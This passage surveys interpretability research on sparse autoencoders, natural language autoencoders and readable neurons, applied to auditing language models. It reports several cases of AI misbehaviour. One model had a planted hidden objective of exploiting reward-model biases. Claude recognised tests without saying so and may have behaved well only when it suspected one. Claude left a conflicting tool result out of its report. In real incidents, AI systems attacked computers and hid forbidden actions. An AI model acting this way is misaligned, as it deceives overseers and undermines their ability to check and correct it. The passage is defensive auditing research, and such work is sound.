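Part of the difficulty lies with the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced good evidence when judged on their own but did not help the agent in a full investigation. Agents used the tools too little, failed to separate useful evidence from noise, or failed to form the right hypothesis from the evidence they had. A skilled person might learn more from the same latents, but *AuditBench* did not test this.

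How much the tools helped also depended on how the model was trained. The five tools that use activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They barely changed the rate on models that had learned from example conversations. The target of Anthropic's auditing game had also learned about its objective from documents, so it may have been an unusually favourable case for interpretability tools.

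### Evaluation awareness and contrastive prompts

Audits of real models have no planted answer to find. Anthropic began to report findings from SAE latents in its system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. The September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 discussed evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Claude sometimes remarked in its answers that it seemed to be in a test, which raised the question of whether it behaved well only because it suspected one.

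The researchers gave the model scenarios designed to tempt it into misconduct, and compared how strongly its latents activated earlier and later in training. The latents whose activation had grown most included some for fake or suspicious content and for tests of AI systems. When the researchers suppressed these, misconduct became more frequent in some tests. This supports the view that recognising a test contributed to the good behaviour. It is less clear that the latents represented tests specifically, since a latent for suspicious content would also respond to a real scam.

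Anthropic used contrastive prompts to find groups of relevant latents for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. A researcher runs the model on prompts that differ mainly in the property of interest and keeps the latents whose activity changes. This removes many latents for grammar and subject matter, which are active on both prompts. But the researcher must already suspect which property matters, so the search is not fully open-ended. Anthropic later said that such workarounds had varied success.

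### A latent for a toxic persona

OpenAI used SAEs to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), its researchers trained an SAE on GPT-4o's base model, which has learned only to predict text. They looked for latents that became more active after the harmful training, then steered the original model with them. Latent number 10 pushed the model furthest towards misalignment.

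The researchers checked the meaning of this latent in several ways. In the base model's training text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. They also looked at which real conversations from the public LMSYS-Chat-1M collection activated it in the chat version of GPT-4o. Among jailbreak prompts, it was most active on those that try to give the assistant a different character. They then read what the model wrote when they artificially raised the latent. The results agreed well enough for them to call it the "toxic persona" latent. Lowering it in misaligned models also reduced their bad behaviour.

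This is a better case of discovery than Golden Gate Claude, because the researchers were looking for an explanation and did not have the concept in advance. The SAE had also learned the latent before the harmful training, so the base model must already have represented something like this character, which the training then strengthened.

The checks support both the latent's label and its effect on behaviour, but they do not show that the discovery needed an SAE. A researcher could also have subtracted the average activation before the harmful training from the average after it, then searched for text that matched the resulting direction.

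### Too many latents to read

By June 2026, Anthropic's researchers considered SAEs valuable for investigating worrying behaviour but awkward to use on whole conversations. An SAE processes one token at a time, so even a short conversation can produce thousands or millions of latent activations. If 100 latents are active on each token, a 1,000-token reply produces 100,000 activations to look through. Many of them concern syntax or particular word choices, which rarely matter for safety.

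Anthropic tested a simple remedy called a turn-averaged SAE. A turn is one message from the user or the assistant. If a turn has T tokens with activations x_1 to x_T, the SAE learns to reconstruct their average:

x̄ = (x_1 + x_2 + … + x_T) / T

The researcher then has one short list of latents for the whole turn instead of T lists.

The researchers trained an ordinary SAE and a turn-averaged one on the middle layer of Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, using conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M. In one conversation, the user asked for the highest number below 100 without the digit 9, and the assistant wrongly answered 95. The strongest latents in the ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic. The strongest latent in the turn-averaged SAE concerned wrong answers to number puzzles, which is what an auditor would want to know.

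Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared the two SAEs on a larger set of turns.

| Test | Turn-averaged SAE | Ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the right turn among ten from its latents | 74% | 95% |
| Preferred as a complete description of the turn | 77% | 23% |

The ordinary SAE was better at telling turns apart because its latents often correspond to particular words or phrases, which can identify a turn without explaining what happened in it. The preference result favours turn-averaging for a first look at a conversation, but it is based on one language model's judgments of the descriptions. It does not show whether turn-averaging helps auditors find more problems.

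Averaging also hides brief events. If a direction has strength 10 on one token of a 1,000-token reply and is absent elsewhere, its strength in the average is 0.01. An auditor looking for one deceptive step in a long task would still need an ordinary SAE or another method that works token by token.

### Natural language autoencoders

A month earlier, Anthropic had published a method that does not use dictionaries, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes an activation in ordinary sentences. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a short introduction for general readers, says the company developed the method because SAEs and attribution graphs, though they had taught its researchers a great deal, produced outputs that experts still had to interpret.

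An NLA consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation x in place of a word in its prompt and writes a text t. The second, the reconstructor, reads only t and predicts the activation. If R(t) is its prediction, training minimises the average of

‖x − R(t)‖²

This is the same error that an SAE minimises, but the information passes through a short text instead of a sparse list of latents. Training has two stages:

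1. Claude Opus 4.5 writes summaries of many pieces of text, with attention to what a model would need in order to predict the next word. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to recover the activations from the summaries.
2. The verbaliser writes new descriptions and gets a higher reward when the reconstructor comes closer to the original activation. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions.

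The first stage explains 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations, and the second raises this to 60 to 80%. Nothing in the second stage directly rewards true or readable descriptions. In early experiments without the first stage, some runs began producing garbled text while reconstruction kept improving. To look for hidden codes in the finished NLAs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. This made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

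### What the descriptions revealed about Claude

Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the NLA's descriptions repeatedly included the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker, well before the prompt mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when "vodka" was replaced with "champagne". The researchers guessed that some training examples had paired translated prompts with untranslated answers, and later found such examples in the data.

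In another test, the user asked Claude to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The NLA's output suggested that Claude had worked out the answer in advance and relied on it instead of the tool. The researchers used sparse features to check this hypothesis, and an attribution graph supported it. Latents for numbers ending in 91 were already active while Claude read the problem, and they outweighed a latent for numbers ending in 92 on the tool's output.

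Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for evaluation awareness that Claude did not express. They took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as showing awareness if any of the tokens' descriptions referred to a test. By this measure, more than 5% of responses showed awareness on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten Claude never mentioned a test. The rate on ordinary coding sessions was 4%, which came from two conversations about designing evaluations.

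No one can directly observe what Claude believes, so the researchers checked the measure by changing conditions that should affect Claude's suspicion that it is being tested. When they rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven evaluations they tried. It also rose and fell as expected when they steered the model towards or away from the idea of being tested. The measure is therefore useful for comparing evaluations, but it can't give the true rate of awareness. On a test involving blackmail, it showed less awareness than Claude had openly expressed.

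NLA descriptions often contain false claims, and further training did not make these less frequent. A description may include an invented quotation, or name the wrong king for a passage about Korean history. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and a claim that recurs across neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. A more fundamental problem is that the verbaliser is a large language model, so it could infer something that the activation did not contain. An SAE encoder has much less capacity to do that.

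The method also takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the second training stage took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token becomes impractical for conversations longer than about 10,000 tokens. SAEs and linear probes need far less compute to run on every token.

### NLAs and SAEs in the same audit

To compare the tools, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the model with the hidden reward-model objective. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated it with different combinations of conversation, training-data search, an SAE and an NLA. They trained the SAE and the NLA on general text that excluded the documents about the Oxford paper, and applied both at the same layer.

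SAEs were among the baselines and did not reliably help in any configuration. They had latents for particular habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the general idea of exploiting reward models. Agents with the NLA could find the hidden objective without the training data, and the NLA also helped agents that had all of it. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate and found descriptions that linked it to known biases of reward models. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of separate habits agents found.

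The NLA had an advantage in this comparison. It began as a copy of the target model, which had been trained on the documents about the Oxford paper, whereas the SAE learned only from the activations in its training data. The result can still be useful, because a company auditing its own model could give an NLA the same advantage. But the test compares two whole procedures, so it can't separate the benefit of written descriptions from the benefit of a verbaliser that starts with the target's knowledge.

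The result also depended on the layer. When an NLA was trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, its descriptions covered particular biases but never reward models. Agents that could search only the first-stage training text, which contained the synthetic documents, did well with search alone, and the NLA added nothing. Agents that could search all the training data did worse, because they expected the fault to come from the later stages and searched mainly there.

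### Hypotheses from collections of text

Some of the best comparisons for discovery come from outside model auditing. HypotheSAEs, a method by Movva, Peng and others (2025), looks for concepts that predict an outcome in a large collection of text. For headlines and clicks, it works in four steps:

1. Convert each headline into an embedding, a vector that represents the meaning of the whole text.
2. Train an SAE on the embeddings.
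3. Select the latents that best predict how many clicks a headline gets.
4. Have a language model describe each selected latent, which gives a hypothesis such as "headlines that express surprise get more clicks".

The researchers then test the hypotheses by labelling headlines for each concept directly. Peng and colleagues report that, on real datasets, the method produced about twice as many statistically significant hypotheses as the baselines, which were choosing coordinates of the embeddings without an SAE, prompting a language model, topic modelling and counting short phrases. On synthetic data with known answers, its F1 score was at least 0.06 higher than theirs. Human raters also found its hypotheses more helpful.

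This evidence meets the standard for discovery much better than the auditing cases do, because the baselines were tested on the same question and the final test did not rely on the latents. Some of the researchers who produced it also proposed the distinction between known and unknown concepts. We can learn little from it about how a language model computes, because the SAE organises embeddings of finished texts. It can be useful for that even if its latents are not the units of computation in any model.

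Sparse autoencoders can also be used to compare two collections of text. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) recorded which latents were active in each document and looked for those whose frequency differed most between the collections. They found larger differences than a language model did when it compared the texts directly, at one-eighth to one-half of the cost. In a comparison of answers from ten leading models, Grok 4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than the other nine.

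Peng and colleagues list other discoveries of this sort. One comparison found that a 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open model, was better than the 7-billion-parameter version at using archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would". A study of the human preference data that companies use to train chat models found that people often preferred toxic responses and tended to reject those that emphasised environmental sustainability. Few people would have thought to test for the second pattern. A company could correct such data before training on it.

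### A missing entry in a protein database

Researchers have also trained SAEs on models of biological sequences. InterPLM (Simon and Zou, 2024) studied ESM-2, a language model trained on the amino acid sequences of proteins. One latent responded to the Nudix box, a short pattern found in certain enzymes. Most of the proteins that strongly activated this latent had the pattern listed in Swiss-Prot, a large protein database, but one did not.

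The researchers checked the protein's structure and a second database, InterPro, which confirmed that the pattern was there. The latent had exposed a gap in Swiss-Prot, and Anthropic notes in a review of such work that InterPLM found several more. In a single layer, latents matched up to 143 known biological concepts, while the model's neurons matched up to 15. But the SAE had many more latents than the layer had neurons, which gave it more chances of a match.

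The second database, InterPro, already contained the right answer. The finding is therefore well checked, but it is a modest discovery because comparing the two databases would have revealed the same gap. A stronger demonstration would be to find a pattern that no database lists and confirm it in a laboratory experiment. One candidate is a set of latents in another protein model, InterProt, that predict how well a certain line of hamster cells produces a protein. These latents have no clear biological interpretation, so they might reflect an unknown mechanism or just an accidental correlation.

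### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team introduced sparse features as a step towards understanding a whole network. For years, its main aim was to break models down into interpretable parts and explain how the parts interact. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that the team now puts more weight on research that could affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier.

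One reason is that developers can no longer rely as much on a model's written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its steps, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Tools that read activations may catch misconduct that no longer appears in the text. Another reason is that, in real incidents, AI systems attacked other people's computers or tried to hide forbidden actions. Investigators wanted to know what the model was thinking when it acted and which circumstances influenced it.

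The team now focuses on detecting misaligned thoughts that a model does not express and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. It also continues basic research into how models think and generalise. Sparse features may still help with this work, but it does not require a complete dictionary of them. To explain one incident, an investigator can use an SAE, an NLA, a probe or a search of the training data, and check the results against each other.

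## Individual neurons as an alternative to learned features

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because a language model's neurons seemed unreadable. In the blind ratings that Bricken and colleagues published in 2023, the median score for neurons was 0 out of 14. In 2026, several groups returned to neurons with newer models and better tools, and found many of them readable. Neurons need no additional training, and together they make up the MLP's whole output, so they leave no reconstruction error. If people can also read them, the benefit of training a sparse autoencoder on an MLP layer is no longer obvious.

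### How a gated neuron works

Most current language models have gated MLPs. A gated neuron takes two readings of its input x, one along a gate direction g and one along an "up" direction u, and multiplies them:

a = SiLU(g·x) · (u·x), where SiLU(v) = v / (1 + e^(−v))

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. If the gate reading is 3 and the up reading is 2, the activation is 2.86 × 2, or about 5.7. If the up reading is −2 instead, the activation is −5.7. If the gate reading is −3 and the up reading is 2, the activation is only −0.28.

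The neuron then adds a·w to the residual stream, where a is its activation and w, its output vector, is its column in the MLP's last weight matrix. The vector w is the same on every token, but a gated neuron's activation can be positive or negative, so the neuron can push the residual stream in two opposite directions, w and −w. Researchers call the two signs of the activation the neuron's poles and often label each pole separately.

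Because w never changes, it can be easier to interpret than the list of texts that activate the neuron. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. One neuron is active on two prompts with no obvious connection, one about a password-cracking tool and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is John the Ripper and the author is John, and in both cases the neuron makes "John" more likely. An automatic description of the text that activates this neuron does not mention the name.

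Dunlap works at Anthropic, and Shone did the research in the Anthropic Fellows Program. They read output vectors with the J-lens, a linear map built by measuring how small changes to an activation affect the model's later processing, averaged over many tokens. The J-lens can also give wrong results. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that some tokens give very noisy measurements, which corrupt the average, and described an improved version that discards most of these measurements.

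### Circuits made of neurons

Marks and colleagues found that circuits of SAE latents were much smaller than circuits of neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a 2026 paper from Transluce and Stanford University, reports that this gap nearly disappears after two changes to the method. The researchers used the same subject–verb agreement tasks and the same way of testing a circuit, this time on Llama 3.1 8B. They measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb form survived with only the circuit intact. They also removed the circuit and kept everything else, which should destroy the preference.

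The first change was to use the neurons' own activations. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the MLP's output, which are as arbitrary as the residual stream's because the last weight matrix has mixed all the neurons together. Using the activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller, so part of the apparent advantage of SAE latents came from a weak baseline.

The second change was a better way to estimate each neuron's effect. Marks and colleagues had averaged gradients from ten points between two inputs. The newer method, RelP, needs only one backward pass. It holds the attention patterns, the normalising divisors and the curved part of SiLU at the values they took on the prompt, then multiplies each neuron's change in activation by the gradient. One correction is necessary for gated neurons. With the curved part fixed at a constant s, the activation is

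a = s · (g·x) · (u·x)

Doubling x makes this four times as large, and multiplying its gradient by x gives 2a, not a. Without a correction, the attribution for every path through an MLP would be twice what it should be, so RelP halves the gradient there.

With both changes, about 200 neurons preserved the model's preference almost perfectly, and removing them almost eliminated it. Circuits of latents from Llama Scope were no sparser for the same accuracy, even though they could include the SAEs' error nodes. On Gemma 2 2B and 9B, neurons did nearly as well as the Gemma Scope SAEs. The result also held when the researchers selected neurons without using contrasting pairs of sentences, which matters because such pairs are hard to write for most behaviours.

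This is the most careful direct comparison between neurons and SAEs, but it covers a narrow grammatical task, and a small circuit can still be hard to interpret. When the researchers also selected connections between neurons, starting from 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to keep 80% of the preference. They list the number of neurons in a full circuit as a limitation and call for better ways to group and describe the neurons.

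They also repeated Lindsey and colleagues' state-capital experiment, which had used a cross-layer transcoder. On the question about Dallas, 257 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had a large estimated effect. The researchers picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, which matched the groups found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For five of the six groups, scaling the activations up or down changed the model's answer, and suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. In most of the 50 questions, changing a single neuron in layer 23 switched the answer from the capital to the state.

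A person chose these groups, as in attribution graphs. Some of the group labels fit their neurons loosely: a neuron in the "say Austin" group has the description "words ending in 'un'", and one in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston. The interventions are better evidence for the groups than the labels are.

### The dispute over superposition

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay Goodfire published in October 2026, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that a network's own neurons are its readable building blocks. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related jobs. Researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%.

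Cammarata helped find the examples that first persuaded many researchers of superposition, in the 2014 image classifier InceptionV1. One neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Elsewhere in the network, a car feature seemed to be stored across a set of unrelated dog neurons for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and knows of no other published circuit like it.

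*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, contains the reinterpretation of each example. The cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes, including a fox's pointed face and a spreading jet of water, and round shapes make its activation negative. The "dog" neurons detect objects that face the camera and have two symmetrical sides, as dogs and cars do in many photographs. The old method generated the image that activated a neuron most, and this image often contained stray dog or cat fur because the training set was full of dogs and cats.

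Unlike the cat-and-car account, the V-shape account explains the round shapes at the negative pole. This helps answer the possible objection that someone who looks long enough will find a phrase to cover any set of images. A description that predicts the neuron's response to new images would be a stronger answer.

According to 高, Cammarata also tried to force superposition to appear by cutting one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network from scratch. If networks pack unrelated features together when they run short of space, each of the ten neurons should have responded to a mixture of them. Instead, the neurons were interpretable but broader in what they detected, and one covered curves that ten separate neurons had detected before. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues did superimpose features, but those features were unrelated by design, so a network with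 too little space had no similar ones to merge.

Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization" in place of superposition. On this account, a neuron comes to detect new patterns during training that branch off from earlier ones. One language model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think the neuron had two unrelated meanings.

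The essay's claims about SAEs are less developed. According to 高, SAE latents responded to a range of inputs several times as wide as the range for the original neurons. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) summarises another finding, that SAEs mostly found copies of existing neurons. If neurons are already sparse and readable, a good SAE should copy them, and the dictionary is then correct but unnecessary. Neither finding applies directly to dictionaries for the residual stream.

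### What counts as one job

The 90% estimate is far higher than earlier results, but the figures are not directly comparable. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. The newer work uses larger models and better tools, and it counts each pole separately, so a neuron with one meaning at each pole no longer counts as mixed.

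The result also depends on the cut-off below which activations are ignored. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic whose weaker activations include other voyages and the steam engines of the period. Suppose that its activations above 70% of the maximum are all about the Titanic, those between 30% and 70% are about other voyages, and the rest are about steam engines. The neuron then responds to one topic if the cut-off is 70%, two related topics if it is 30%, and three if there is no cut-off. Bricken and colleagues had sampled the whole range of strengths and scored each interval, which is a much stricter test for neurons.

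Cammarata acknowledges all this and warns against reading too much into a single score. In small samples of strong activations studied more closely, about 97% of cases were not an arbitrary mixture. A neuron can also look more mixed than it is. The Titanic neuron seemed to have unrelated functions partly because the tool looked only at the preceding text, while the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat".

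### Testing neurons by prediction

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), replaces some of these judgements with measurements. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides each MLP into many small ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

On each token, the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neurons in the chosen experts, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. This partly justifies ignoring weak activations when labelling a neuron, although a small average rise in loss could hide a large effect on rare tokens.

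They then grouped each neuron's activations by circuit, meaning which earlier neurons had driven it and which later ones used its output. They call each group a mode. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic, but they claim that a neuron has few roles and that a short description can cover them.

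To test the descriptions, which AI agents wrote after running experiments on each neuron, they gave them to a language model that could not see the activations:

- It could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- Its predictions of strong activations, put in place of the real ones, repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.
- It could write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

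The second test is the most convincing, because a description has to predict the strength of the activation well enough for the rest of the model to use the predicted value. The first is easy to pass because random text rarely mentions Colorado, so even a vague description such as "places in the western United States" would score well. Text about Utah, or text about Colorado on which the neuron does not activate, would be a harder test.

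### One concept at a time

Shone and Dunlap's first study examines three old objections to using neurons as units of analysis: that they respond to unrelated inputs, that the way a concept is represented changes from layer to layer, and that facts are spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the residual stream and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

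The 1% figure does not count every polysemantic neuron. A neuron could add one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative, so it would have two meanings but never add both at once. A neuron can also respond to unrelated inputs, as the "John" neuron does. This hardly matters when explaining what a neuron did on a particular token, because the sign of the activation is known. It matters more for monitoring, because an alarm for discussion of password cracking that relied on the "John" neuron would also go off on questions about the Bible.

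The second study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tests such uses. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons from their descriptions, most activating passages and J-lens readings, without labelled examples. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searching for keywords or similar text did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAE probes had also failed to beat ordinary classifiers when labels were available. Adding the neurons' output vectors steered the model about as well as trained methods did.

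The same study compared the neurons of finetuned models with those of the original models to find hidden behaviours such as backdoors. The comparison helped an auditor, but it requires the original model, which an outsider may not have. Shone and Dunlap also examined models that developers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks, and concluded that most of the methods they tested hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

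### More neurons in larger models

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, counting how many neurons had to stay on per token in each model to keep the rise in loss at 2.9%.

In all four families of dense models, which have no separate experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. For Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so it still needed about 20 times as many as the smallest.

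| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The model that Goodfire studied also looks less sparse when the count includes its shared expert, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. With the shared expert's neurons included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. If all the active neurons are ranked together, the model needs about 12% of them.

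In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that the router explained much of the neurons' apparent selectivity. A neuron in an expert receives only the tokens that the router sends there, so it may respond to few kinds of token because it receives few kinds. The neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering algorithm sorted the same tokens instead of the router. It is unknown whether this also applies to Goodfire's model.

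These counts limit how useful readable neurons are, because nobody can read 286,000 labels for one token, however clear each label is. They don't contradict the claim that single neurons are readable, since inneratom-ai has not yet tested the 90% estimate. The largest cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 235 active latents per token, with an error of about 21.7%. The models and measures differ, so the comparison is rough, but a learned dictionary gives a far shorter, less accurate list. The neuron list can also be short for one narrow behaviour, as the 200-neuron grammar circuits show.

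### Where there are no neurons

The strongest remaining argument for SAEs is that the residual stream has no neurons to interpret. Most of the well-known SAEs, including those for Claude 3 Sonnet, were trained on the residual stream rather than the MLP.

Readable neurons don't rule out superposition in Llama 3.1 8B. The model has 14,336 neurons in each of 32 layers, or 458,752 in total, and all of them write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. Their output vectors cannot all be perpendicular, even if each neuron has a single clear meaning. Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains.

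Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but none in the neurons. Linsefors argues that the residual stream has much more need for compression, and that superposition everywhere would cause so much interference that the need to correct the resulting errors would probably outweigh the benefit. Linsefors also cites a method that breaks a model's weights into components, which found fewer active components in the MLPs than there are neurons. On this view, Bricken and colleagues looked for superposition in the wrong place when they trained their first dictionary on MLP neurons. Later dictionaries were trained on the residual stream, where Linsefors does expect something like it.

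A list of active neurons also leaves out part of what a model represents at a token. It shows what each MLP added, but not what attention brought in from other tokens or what was already in the token's embedding. An SAE on the residual stream takes the sum of all three as input. Linear probes and natural language autoencoders can use the same input, so a residual-stream SAE should be compared with them rather than with neurons.
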